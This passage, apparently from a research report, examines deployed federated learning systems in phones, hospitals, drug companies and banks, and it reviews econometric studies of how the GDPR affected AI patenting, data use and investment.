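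## Deployed systems on phones and in hospitals, drug companies and banks

Research papers mostly give reasons for federated learning in general. With a working system, it is possible to check whose data the participants were protecting, which laws covered those data, and what the participants gained. The best-documented systems differ a great deal on these points:

| System | Clients | What left each client | Reach of privacy law |
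|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | Phones | Model updates | GDPR in Europe, CCPA in California |
| EXAM | 20 health institutions | Model weights and a few summary figures | Mostly laws outside the EU |
| FeTS | 71 hospitals and research centres | Model updates | HIPAA, the GDPR and others |
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | Masked gradients for part of the model | Hardly any |
| Swift's fraud trial | 13 banks | Results of local training | Hardly any, because the payments were artificial |

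### Google's keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was one of the company's first products to use federated learning. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) lists models that predict the next word, correct typing errors and complete phrases. What people type stays on their phones, which send only model updates.

Google later added differential privacy to its federated training of Gboard models. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty models trained this way. By then, all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had a formal privacy guarantee, and Google had decided not to launch another neural language model for Gboard without one.

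They state the strength of the guarantee with a number ρ, which ranged from 0.2 to 2 across the models. A standard formula turns ρ into the more familiar ε:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

If δ is 1 in 100,000, ε ranges from about 3.2 for the best-protected models to 11.6 for the least protected. In the worst case, an attacker who thought it 50% likely that a certain person's phone took part in the training could become 96% sure at an ε of 3.2, and nearly certain at 11.6. Noise on this scale can still stop a model from memorising one person's messages.

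Only two of the models also used secure aggregation. For the others, no cryptography prevented Google's server from reading a single phone's update before adding the noise. Such individual updates are the kind most likely to count as personal data.

Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as "a fully privacy preserving ML technology stack" and present the work as a way to improve typing while protecting users, not as a response to a law. Neither the GDPR nor the CCPA requires differential privacy, so Google's launch rule goes further than any explicit legal duty. The company may have wanted to anticipate regulation, or it may equally have been responding to its own researchers, who had known since 2016 that updates could leak words.

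Zhang and colleagues also expect trusted hardware to matter more for features that use generative AI. A phone can't easily train a very large model, so some of the training might move to protected servers, and people's text might have to move with it. Google would still aim to limit who can see the text, but it would drop the rule that the text never leaves the phone.

### A COVID-19 model trained in 20 institutions

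In spring 2020, hospitals wanted to predict which patients arriving with suspected COVID-19 would soon need oxygen or a ventilator. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had already developed a model on its own patients. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes how 20 institutions on four continents retrained that model together and called the result EXAM.

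Each site trained the model on a chest X-ray and about 20 other facts for each patient, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The sites sent their model weights to a central server after each pass through their data, for 200 rounds. Each site also reported to the server how well the model was doing on its own test patients, and all of them rescaled their data using averages from the Boston hospitals.

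The federated model predicted which patients would need treatment much better than models trained at a single site. Dayan and colleagues compared them by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who went on to need treatment than to one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The single-site models averaged 0.795 on their own site's patients and 0.667 across all the sites' patients, while the federated model averaged 0.920.

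These figures compare federated training with each site working alone, so they show the gain from collaborating, which a pooled database might also have provided. Much of the benefit probably went to small sites. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site, and the three largest sites had more than half of the 16,148 cases.

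*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), a later study of 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals, found the same pattern. The significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Federated training also raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. A large hospital with a simple model may therefore have little to gain from joining a federation, whether or not privacy law permits the alternatives.

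Dayan and colleagues write that health institutions use federated learning mainly to keep their data secure and private and to "adhere to data compliance measures". The GDPR can't have been the main source of those measures, because the only European site was in Cambridge, where EU law applied until the end of 2020, and most of the others were in North America and Asia. Federated learning didn't remove the need for permission, and each site went through its own ethics review. The boards either waived patients' consent or exempted the study.

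Speed was probably as important as compliance. The organisers recruited the institutions between March and May 2020 and published the model by the end of October. Agreeing on how to transfer patient records among eight countries could easily have taken longer.

EXAM's privacy protection was fairly basic. The sites encrypted their connections, but the server still received each site's own weights. In an experiment, the model did about as well when sites sent only the largest 25% of their weight changes. Dayan and colleagues group this method with differential privacy techniques, but without added noise it doesn't guarantee differential privacy.

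Keeping the data apart also meant that the researchers couldn't see most sites' records, so they could study the model's mistakes in detail at only one hospital, in Massachusetts. It was one of three test hospitals that had taken no part in the training, though all three shared an ethics approval with the Boston group that built the original model. EXAM was only for research, and no regulator had approved it.

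The chip company NVIDIA organised the study, and the sites used its software. The first author later became an officer of a company that sells federated learning systems. Both facts give a reason to publicise a success, though neither makes the results wrong.

### Brain tumours at 71 sites

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS), led by the University of Pennsylvania, was larger. In it, 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and usually fatal brain tumour, on MRI scans (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*). Few hospitals see enough cases to train such a model alone. The scans came from 6,314 patients and formed the largest glioblastoma dataset reported at the time.

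Pati and colleagues cite HIPAA and the GDPR together as one of several reasons why pooling data is hard to do worldwide, along with privacy, data ownership, intellectual property, and limits on networks and storage. According to *OpenFL*, a paper on the project's software, the aim was to overcome "legal, privacy, and data-ownership challenges". The GDPR applied to a good part of the project, since the participants included hospitals in Germany, Spain, Austria, Greece and the Netherlands.

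The project had three stages:

| Model | Cases | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, trained on public data | 231 | 16 |
| Preliminary federated model | 2,471 | 35 |
| Final federated model | 6,314 | 71 |

The final model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons would remove more accurately than the initial one. Its overlap with experts' outlines was 33% higher, at about 0.82 compared with 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The improvement was 27% for patients from hospitals that had taken no part in training.

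Nearly all of this came from the first 35 sites. The final model used more than twice as many cases as the preliminary one but was not significantly better on a central test set. The researchers point out that the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between human experts, so there may have been little left to gain.

Pati and colleagues also tried a simpler form of collaboration, in which four large cancer centres each trained a model on their own scans and the models' predictions were combined. The final federated model was not significantly better than this combination. They conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaborating, but the result also suggests that the four centres could have done about as well by sharing finished models once, without dozens of rounds of federated training. Sharing models trained on patients' scans would still raise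 legal questions.

FeTS pooled some patient data. Six hospitals provided 590 cases for testing only, and the organisers gathered 332 of these in one place to spare the hospitals further tests. The law evidently didn't prevent that for those patients. This suggests that federated learning was a choice for some of the 71 sites, though it doesn't show that all of them could have sent their scans.

Shared data also helped with quality control. The researchers noticed errors in one site's tumour outlines only after training, when they saw that the model scored unusually badly there. They had seen similar errors in a small sample of scans that the site had shared. The errors didn't seem to harm the shared model, but they came from only one of 71 sites. They could have done much more damage in a consortium of three hospitals.

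The project released its models to the public, but routine use has been slower. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, a July 2026 review, still describes the approach as one that "may become essential" for clinical trials across several hospitals.

### Ten drug companies and their trade secrets

MELLODDY is the best comparison case because its participants had strong reasons to keep their data separate that had almost nothing to do with privacy law. Borfitz (2019) reported in *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* that the three-year project had launched that June with 17 partners. Ten were drug companies, including Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and the rest included universities, start-ups and technology companies.

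The companies wanted to predict how small molecules would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether a compound would block a certain protein or prove toxic. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results report, they trained models on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. The GDPR and the CCPA don't apply to these measurements because they describe chemicals rather than people.

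Most of the compounds had no patent yet, so the companies treated them as trade secrets and wouldn't share the data with one another, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022). The project's official description on researchportal.be gives the aim as learning from competitors' data "without mutual disclosure". Even the fact that two companies were working on similar molecules was confidential, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*.

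The companies built the model in two parts to protect these secrets. All ten together trained the "trunk", which turned a description of a molecule into a list of numbers. Each company then trained its own "head", which used those numbers to predict the results of that company's tests. The heads stayed private, so no company had to reveal which diseases or proteins it was working on. Before training, each company also removed the names of its tests and the original chemical structures, leaving only coded descriptions of the molecules.

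Sharing the trunk was still risky because an attacker with one company's update could tell, with more than 90% accuracy, whether a particular compound was in that company's training data. A competitor could use this to learn a good deal about the company's plans. The partners considered differential privacy but decided that the noise it adds would make the model unacceptably inaccurate. Gboard could add noise without losing too much accuracy because it trains on a huge number of phones, while MELLODDY had ten clients.

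The partners used secure aggregation instead, together with audits of the software. A company could still discover that somebody in the project had tested a certain compound, but not who. A change in membership, however, could reveal the company's identity. If all ten companies take part in one round and nine in the next, a compound detectable only in the first round probably belonged to the company that left. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups.

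This protection would work less well for patients. A drug company mainly cares that nobody can trace a compound back to it. But if a model is trained only on people with HIV, anyone who learns that a patient's record was used also learns that the patient has HIV, whichever hospital supplied the record. A consortium of hospitals that copied MELLODDY's design would therefore still have a problem under the GDPR.

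Even so, the drug companies protected their molecules more carefully than EXAM protected its patients' data, because EXAM's server could read each site's weights. Commercial secrecy can evidently lead to precautions at least as strong as privacy law does.

All ten companies got better models, but the gains were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review from September 2026, reports improvements of 4% and 2% in a measure called relative improvement of proximity to perfection. The name suggests that it measures how much of the gap to a perfect score a model has closed. If so, a model that scored 0.70 would have risen to about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12%. Malpetti and colleagues cite 12% as the improvement in both accuracy and generalisability, which seems to overstate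 the gain in accuracy.

Drug companies have continued to use federated learning. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, an article from April 2026, describes TuneLab, a platform where Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in return for letting Lilly train the models on their data. Five companies are also running a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and other biological drugs. The article presents federated learning as a response to a shortage of training data.

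Companies are sometimes willing to pool commercial data. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, from November 2025, reports that companies in the European project eTRANSAFE shared information from more than 10,000 drug safety studies and explored sharing raw toxicity data. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, also by industry researchers, is more pessimistic and describes merging private datasets for research as unfeasible because of confidentiality and intellectual property. Companies' willingness to share presumably depends on how much a competitor could learn. A company loses less by revealing that an abandoned compound damages the liver than by revealing what it plans to patent next year.

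MELLODDY shows that organisations will build a large federated system without pressure from privacy law. Its ten drug companies belong to the industry Hogan Lovells had in mind when it argued that the GDPR favours federated learning for patient data. So a drug company that uses federated learning for clinical trial records may be responding to the GDPR, to habits it formed in projects like MELLODDY, or to both.

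MELLODDY received a grant from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the drug industry, so the wish to protect trade secrets may not have been enough on its own to start the project. Hospitals also have less to lose commercially by sharing scans than drug companies have by sharing unpatented compounds. Privacy law could therefore matter more for hospitals, even though competing drug companies managed to collaborate without it.

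### Banks and payment fraud

Fraudsters often move money through several banks, and each bank sees only part of the trail. In December 2024 Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced a project with Google Cloud to train a fraud model across institutions. Payment Expert (2024) reported that banks lacked data partly because of "concerns and regulations around data sharing", but did not name a regulation. According to Finextra, Swift would manage the central server, and Google Cloud said the plan also involved trusted hardware.

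In September 2025, Swift announced the results of tests with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo (Swift, 2025). In a test on ten million artificial transactions, a federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. In a separate test, the banks used other privacy-enhancing technologies to check suspicious accounts with one another in real time.

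"Twice as effective" is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A model that catches 80 frauds in 100 instead of 40 is much less useful if it also blocks ten times as many legitimate payments. As in EXAM, the comparison was with a bank working alone, not with a pooled database.

Because the transactions were artificial, the trial avoided most of the legal questions. The banks had no customer data to protect and could lawfully have put all ten million transactions on one server. The trial could test whether the technology worked but not whether it would satisfy a data protection regulator. Swift said it would recruit more banks and then run a second phase on real transactions. That phase would be much better evidence about the law, since Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, would have to meet the GDPR's requirements for its Italian customers. No results from it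 seem to be public yet.

Privacy law may well be one of the "regulations" that worry the banks, but banks also have other reasons to be cautious. Banking confidentiality covers payment records, and a competitor could learn from them who a bank's customers are and how much they spend.

### FLoC and the European Economic Area

Google's Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) looks like a case in which the GDPR kept federated learning out of Europe. Google designed it as an alternative to third-party cookies, which let advertisers recognise a browser across websites. With FLoC, a browser would share with websites only its cohort, a group of browsers with similar histories.

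Google began a trial of FLoC in 2021 in the United States and some other countries. AdExchanger reported that Google engineer Michael Kleber told an industry group the trial would not run in the European Economic Area. It was unclear who would be the controller and who the processor when a browser was placed in a cohort. A few hours later, Chrome product manager Marshall Vale wrote that Google still planned to test FLoC in Europe, according to a later AdExchanger article.

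9to5Google (2021) reported a German regulator's warning that assigning people to cohorts could count as processing personal data, which would then require freely given consent. France's CNIL was being "particularly attentive", and Google was consulting the Irish regulator.

Despite its name, FLoC didn't use federated learning. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says so in its description of the trial. The software turned each browser's history into a string of 50 bits, so that similar histories gave similar strings. It then split the strings into two groups by their first bit, split each group again by the next bit, and continued as long as both halves would have at least 2,000 qualifying users. The browsers had no model to train, so they had no model updates to send.

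FLoC is therefore poor evidence that the GDPR holds back federated learning. The Swedish heart failure pilot, which reportedly ended after the regulator's assessment, is more direct evidence. FLoC suggests that keeping raw data on people's devices doesn't settle who the controller is, which is also a problem for federated systems.

The regulators' doubts about FLoC had some basis. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (2022) describes a test on a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices. A single week's cohort could not identify anyone because too many people shared it. But a browser's cohort changed over time, and the sequence of cohorts could be unique. Thousands of browsers might be in cohort 212 this week, but perhaps only one of them was in cohort 1,340 last week and cohort 87 the week before. A company that recorded the cohort numbers could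 recognise that browser on different websites, even with third-party cookies turned off.

Google replaced FLoC with the Topics API, which told advertisers about a user's broad interests (WICG, *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*). Topics was part of the Privacy Sandbox, Google's wider set of replacements for cookies. In October 2025, after Google had decided to keep offering third-party cookies in Chrome, Chavez (2025) announced changes to the whole programme in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*. The German version, *Aktuelle Pläne für Privacy Sandbox-Technologien*, lists Topics among the technologies Google was retiring and gives low adoption as the reason.

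The GDPR delayed FLoC in Europe, but it doesn't seem to have ended the Privacy Sandbox. Advertisers could still use cookies, and too few switched to the more private tools. Hospitals and banks face a similar choice whenever pooling data is lawful and easier than federated learning.

### How many projects reach real use

A 2024 systematic review found that only about 5% of published health studies on federated learning involved real-life use. In most of the others, researchers simulated a federation by dividing a dataset they already had between imaginary hospitals and training a model as if the parts couldn't be combined. Oldenhof and colleagues make the same observation about federated learning in general, and Malpetti and colleagues note that most reviews of biomedical work consider simulations. In 2022, Pati and colleagues identified only two earlier real-world studies in health, EXAM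 and a breast cancer project with five sites.

Simulations can test algorithms, but they provide little evidence of privacy law's influence, because the data are already in one place, as Sheller and colleagues' brain scans were. If 1,000 papers on federated learning in medicine appeared in a year and 5% involved real use, only 50 would describe organisations that had adopted the method. A rise in the number of papers could therefore reflect academic fashion more than adoption by hospitals.

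EXAM and FeTS were real federations, because separate institutions trained on data that they kept, but doctors weren't relying on EXAM to treat patients when its results appeared. Of the systems described here, only Gboard clearly delivered federated models to ordinary users on a large scale.

Organisers mention many obstacles, and most of them are practical:

- Participants have to prepare their data in the same way without seeing one another's records. Dayan and colleagues say this makes an old problem in medical research harder.
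- Large consortia are expensive and difficult to run, and every site needs its own computing power.
- Errors at one site can go unnoticed until training is over.
- Secure aggregation hides how much each participant contributed, which makes it difficult to share out any income from the model.

Malpetti and colleagues list legal work, along with methods and infrastructure, among the issues that institutions must deal with before starting a federated learning project. The law may therefore encourage a hospital to choose federated learning over pooling data, but also make the project less likely to get beyond a pilot.

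Case reports can't show how often this happens, because organisations seldom write about projects they abandoned. The Swedish pilot's fate is known partly because Valadi and colleagues mention it in a paper about attacks. Suppose 100 groups of hospitals consider federated learning. Thirty give up because their lawyers object, 60 can't agree on a data format or run out of money, and ten finish and publish. If all ten mention the GDPR as a reason for their choice, their papers would suggest that the law had encouraged federated learning every time, even though it had stopped three times as many projects as were completed.

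Published accounts may also be wrong about why the successful projects were undertaken. NVIDIA, Intel and Google Cloud took part in projects described here, and all three sell products that can be used for federated learning. Compliance with privacy law is a better sales argument than distrust between partners. A bank or hospital that mainly feared losing control of its data might also prefer to cite the law, since that sounds less selfish.

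## Statistical studies of firms before and after the GDPR

Case reports leave out the projects that organisations dropped or never considered. Economists have data on thousands of firms, including those that changed nothing, so in principle they could show whether the GDPR pushed organisations towards federated learning. No published study appears to have done this. The existing studies measure patents, profits, stored data and research spending, so they provide only indirect evidence about federated learning.

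These studies are still useful because they show what firms did when personal data became harder to use. A firm can use less data, move the work to a country with looser rules, or use data differently, for example by training models on records where they are stored. Federated learning is one form of the last response, so if most firms chose the first two, the GDPR probably did little to spread it.

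### How difference-in-differences works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much a group affected by a law changed over some period, and subtract the change in a similar group that the law didn't affect. Suppose somebody had surveyed hospitals about federated learning and found these (invented) shares using it:

| | 2017 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
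| European hospitals | 2% | 10% | +8 points |
| Hospitals elsewhere | 3% | 8% | +5 points |

Hospitals elsewhere gained 5 points without the GDPR, presumably because the software improved and the idea became better known. European hospitals would probably have gained about 5 points without the law too, so its estimated effect is 8 − 5 = 3 points.

This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by the same amount before the law, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it. If the EU funded a lot of federated research after 2017, for example, the funding would account for some of the 3 points.

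The GDPR also makes it hard to find an unaffected group, because it covers many organisations outside Europe. Suppose 2 of the 5 points gained by hospitals outside Europe came from American hospitals that adopted federated learning to work with European partners. Without the GDPR, hospitals outside Europe would have gained only 3 points, so the true effect in Europe would be 5 points and the study would have missed 2 of those points.

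Firms had two years to prepare before the GDPR applied in May 2018, so a study that uses that date as its cutoff may count some of the law's effect as part of the "before" period.

In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of this literature, Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) point out that AI investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe. They don't think the GDPR can account for most of that gap. A comparison of European and American firms over those years will therefore reflect the American boom as well as any effect of the law.

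### The shift towards data-saving AI

*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) is the study most often relevant to claims about privacy law and AI methods. It covers AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021, sorted by how much data each technology needs. It compares applicants more exposed to EU markets with those less exposed, before and after the GDPR.

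Applicants more exposed to the GDPR shifted from "data-intensive" AI towards "data-saving" AI, and firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift. The blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes passages from the study that put the change at about 1% in absolute terms for exposed applicants generally. For EU-based applicants, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5. If these are shares of all their AI patents, about 16 more applications in every 1,000 were data-saving and 15 fewer were data-intensive. The change was small, but it went against the trend of the 2010s, when AI patenting as a whole moved towards data-intensive methods.

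Whether this says anything about federated learning depends on what counts as data-saving. Martin and von Grafenstein list four kinds of technology in that class:

- rules-based systems, which follow instructions that people wrote
- Bayesian methods, which combine data with prior assumptions
- transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained for another task
- synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones

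Federated learning isn't on the list and wouldn't fit very well. The four methods reduce the number of real examples a developer needs, while federated learning allows the use of just as many without collecting them in one place.

The data-intensive class consists of deep learning, and most federated systems train deep learning models. A patent for training a keyboard's neural network across phones could therefore have been counted in this class, where patenting fell. Some federated patents may have counted as data-saving because they also involved transfer learning or synthetic data. Without a separate count of federated patents, the result can't show whether the GDPR raised or lowered patenting in federated learning.

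Data-saving methods may even compete with federated learning. A bank in Milan that can't get other banks' fraud records could join a federation, or adapt an existing model using its own records and some synthetic ones. The second option needs no partners and no joint controller agreement. So a shift towards data-saving AI is evidence that firms respond to privacy law by changing their methods, but it may have left some of them with less need for federated learning.

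Frey and colleagues also conclude that the GDPR appears to have reduced overall AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established firms. Martin and von Grafenstein give the reduction as 1.1% after 2018. That reduction is relative to the number expected without the GDPR, since the actual number of patents rose fast. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) count applications to the European Patent Office and find that EU applicants filed 98% more core AI applications in 2021 than in an average year from 2016 to 2020.

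EU-based firms account for most of the shift, so anything besides the GDPR that held back deep learning in Europe after 2018 could have produced a similar pattern. Weak AI investment is an obvious possible cause, because deep learning needs expensive computing.

*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Lund University, looked for the same shift on a smaller scale. It compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those from Canada and Israel between 2011 and 2021, and found no significant effect on the total number of AI patents or the share in data-saving fields. With only five countries, it could easily have missed a change of one or two percentage points, so it doesn't contradict the larger study, but it suggests that the effect is not large enough to be obvious.

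### Patents for privacy technology

A second way to look for a response is to count privacy-related patents. Frey and Presidente (2024) did this in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, using data on 276,638 patenting firms in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They excluded EU firms from the main analysis so that other events in the European economy wouldn't distort the results. They compared the remaining firms by how much they were likely to sell to European consumers.

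The measure of exposure is rather crude. Each firm's score is the share of output that its industry in its country sold to EU consumers in 2010. An Indian software company with no European customers therefore has the same score as one that sells only to Europe.

Frey and Presidente found that, among technology firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the GDPR was associated with 2.1% lower profits after it took effect, but no change in sales. One-off expenses and wage bills rose, which is consistent with firms buying new systems and hiring compliance staff. The drop in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019, though there are fewer data for that year. They found no such effect in manufacturing or mining, which makes other explanations less likely, but they say they do not necessarily interpret the link as causal.

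They counted a patent as GDPR-related if it contained terms such as "privacy", "user data" or "personal data". Many federated learning patents would qualify, but the count also includes a great deal of compliance software, such as their own examples of a tool for managing people's consent and a way to delete personal data from a blockchain.

Firms that were more exposed through sales to EU consumers did not file significantly more of these patents. The increase appeared only among firms in industries that import digital products and services from the EU. Frey and Presidente suggest that these firms developed their own technology because European suppliers had become more expensive or worse.

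The estimate is an increase of about 70% for each unit of import exposure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 190%. It rests on 2,295 observations, compared with 273,467 for the estimate of total patents, which didn't change. This is suggestive evidence that the law redirected some research towards privacy, but only weak evidence of how much.

Tomić and Dragičević define privacy technology by patent class instead, using computer security and cryptography. They compare yearly averages for 2015–17 and 2019–22, first for all patents and then for those they consider high quality:

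| Privacy-technology patents | EU growth | US growth |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| High-quality applications | 70.9% | 44.2% |

After the GDPR, Europe fell behind on the full count but pulled ahead on the filtered count. The full count is the opposite of what one would expect if the law had created strong demand for European privacy technology. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the law may have discouraged low-value filings while preserving or stimulating substantial ones.

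That conclusion depends heavily on how high-quality patents are defined. A patent counts as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. Inventors from Munich, Lyon and Brussels therefore meet the test, but inventors from Boston, Austin and Seattle don't. Faster European growth on this measure could reflect better inventions or more work across borders, perhaps because EU research grants encourage it.

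They also built a synthetic EU from a mix of 70% American and 30% Japanese figures, which closely matched Europe's privacy patents before 2018. Afterwards the real EU fell 4.6 percentage points below the mix. When they repeated the exercise for 11 other countries, as if each had adopted the GDPR, the EU's shortfall ranked only third of the 12, so a gap that size is quite likely to arise by chance.

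Their patent classes have the same drawback here as the data-saving class. A patent on encryption for secure aggregation might fall under cryptography, but a patent on federated training itself would fit better under neural networks, which they count as AI.

The patent-analytics company PatSnap measures the field more directly. Its *Federated & Privacy-Preserving ML Patent Landscape in 2026* finds 19,996 patent families (groups of applications for one invention) and reports that filings grew by 123% over three years. China is the leading jurisdiction, and Huawei is the leading applicant, with 586 families. The report has no comparison group, and its count includes other kinds of privacy-preserving machine learning besides federated learning. China's lead makes it unlikely that the GDPR is the main cause of the growth, although Huawei also sells in Europe and China has its own data laws.

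Patents show what firms invented, but not what they bought or used. Martin and von Grafenstein distinguish two markets for what firms buy and use. The first is for data-governance software, which tracks consent, controls access and documents compliance. It has grown into a substantial industry since the mid-2010s, largely because of the GDPR, though American companies dominate it. The second is for tools that analyse restricted data without exposing them, such as homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation. Except for synthetic data, these tools have struggled commercially.

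Federated learning has much more in common with the second group. Martin and von Grafenstein base their judgement of that market on their own ongoing research, which outsiders can't yet check, but the pattern makes sense because every company that handles personal data has to document what it does and answer people's requests, while few need to train a model with other companies.

### Changes to products and data management

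German firms seem to have put some of their effort into adapting their existing products. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (2023), by Blind, Niebel and Rammer, uses data on German firms up to 2020. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the GDPR did not reduce the firms' total innovation. Sales from products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8%, and sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for much of the change.

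Blind and colleagues think that firms may have found ways to improve existing products by reorganising their data. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms changed products to comply with the law, and that these changes counted as innovations. Both explanations involve using data differently, but neither points to federated learning in particular. A firm is much more likely to have added a consent screen than to have rebuilt how it trains its models. The GDPR also applies throughout Germany, so the sample has no truly unaffected group, only firms affected to different degrees.

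Cao and Kretschmer, whose work Martin and von Grafenstein also review, report a more encouraging result for large American financial companies. Five years after the GDPR took effect, companies with a larger share of their market in Europe were investing more in machine learning. Cao and Kretschmer attribute this to the law forcing companies to standardise and integrate their data, a step AI requires anyway.

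Tidier internal data could help federated learning, since hospitals or banks can't train a shared model until their columns match, but such data also make ordinary central training easier. The sample was only 11 companies, all of them rich, and most of their business was presumably outside the GDPR's reach.

### Firms that used less data

Demirer and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how much data firms gave up, by comparing European and American customers of one global cloud-computing provider. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, by 2020 the European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than expected from the American firms and earlier trends. This amounts to about 13% less data for each unit of computing.

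Demirer and colleagues infer that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%. Martin and von Grafenstein reject that figure because the calculation assumes that the law makes storage more expensive relative to computing, but the GDPR regulates both. They also find it odd that manufacturers cut storage most, by 40%, when software and service companies generally hold more personal data. They think the American AI boom may explain much of the gap.

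Demand for cloud services in Europe roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, so the 26% reflects slower growth rather than a decline in use. Federated learning would be hard to detect in such figures, because a hospital that joins a federation stores the same records as before and still has to train on them.

Reductions in online tracking can be temporary. In one study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, European news sites served visitors from Europe an average of about 87 third-party cookies just before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and about 32 just after, but the number later rose to about 58. Firms evidently cut back at first, then resumed much of the tracking once they had consent banners and a better idea of what regulators would tolerate. A company that could restore its old practices with a banner had little reason to rebuild its systems around a new training method such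 as federated learning.

Two studies find larger or broader declines in innovation:

- Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, compared countries before and after the EU announced the GDPR. According to Northeastern University, the data covered more than 550,000 AI patents filed in the United States from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. Countries under the GDPR had lower rates of AI patenting afterwards than the others did.
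- *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, a 2025 working paper from the Finnish research institute ETLA, followed the world's largest research spenders in drugs and biotechnology from 2013 to 2023. It used the fact that countries introduced strict privacy laws at different times. Four years after a law took effect, the firms it covered were spending about 39% less on research.

The first result agrees with the fall in EU patenting that Frey and colleagues found, but it comes from comparing whole countries, so it can't separate firms that depend on personal data from those that don't. It also relies on American patents, which European inventors may seek only for their more valuable ideas. Yoon and colleagues found a larger effect in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty. That would fit the idea that vague rules deter firms more than strict ones, although the study's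 measures of national culture are based partly on surveys of IBM employees from around 1970.

The drug-company figure is so large that it needs a lot of evidence. A company spending €1 billion a year on research would have cut it to about €610 million. Much of a drug company's research, such as the work on molecules in MELLODDY, doesn't involve personal data, so privacy law would have to have a very large effect on the rest. For the GDPR, the fourth year was 2022, after the pandemic had changed many drug companies' research plans. Multinationals are also hard to sort by whether a law covered them, because an American company that runs a trial in Germany has to follow the GDPR there.

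Hospitals probably matter most for federated learning, and the evidence on them is mixed. In studies summarised by Frey and Presidente, Miller and Tucker found that American hospitals adopted fewer data-intensive technologies in states where privacy law restricted the release of health information. In Finland, one study found that the GDPR didn't reduce research using medical registries, but a later national law on reusing health data did. Researchers at a German university hospital wanted to share datasets but, by one account, ended up sharing very little because compliance was so complicated. The published outcome was mainly less sharing, although one would expect people in this situation to turn to federated learning.

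### Work and money that moved elsewhere

The change after May 2018 was clearer in investment than in research. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of several studies, the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by about 22% to 25% compared with the United States and earlier trends. The average deal shrank by up to 33.8%. American investors accounted for most of the decline, and young companies that relied on data lost the most.

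These effects are large, although the American boom may again have widened the gap. They show that investment went elsewhere, not that companies moved their training to another country. The shift in investment may still have affected federated learning, because European start-ups selling privacy tools need the same investors as other start-ups.

The evidence that research itself left Europe is much weaker. One study argued that the GDPR drove clinical trials out, but Martin and von Grafenstein find serious faults in it. The study grouped EU countries with non-EU countries whose privacy laws the EU recognises as adequate, even though trial numbers levelled off in the EU and fell in the others. It also made no allowance for Covid-19.

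Tomić and Dragičević tested the related claim that Europeans invent AI and American companies patent it, and found a net flow in the opposite direction. In 2022, applicants in the EU filed the equivalent of about 98 AI patents invented in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 invented in the EU. Companies could still have moved their data or computing abroad, which patents wouldn't show.

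### Which response the figures favour

Firms seem to have used less data after the GDPR, though the drop was probably smaller than the largest estimates suggest. Several studies using different data find that European firms stored less data, patented less AI or spent less than comparable firms elsewhere. Most of these studies have the same weakness, which is that Europe and America were also diverging for other reasons. The partial return of cookies also suggests that some firms cut back only briefly.

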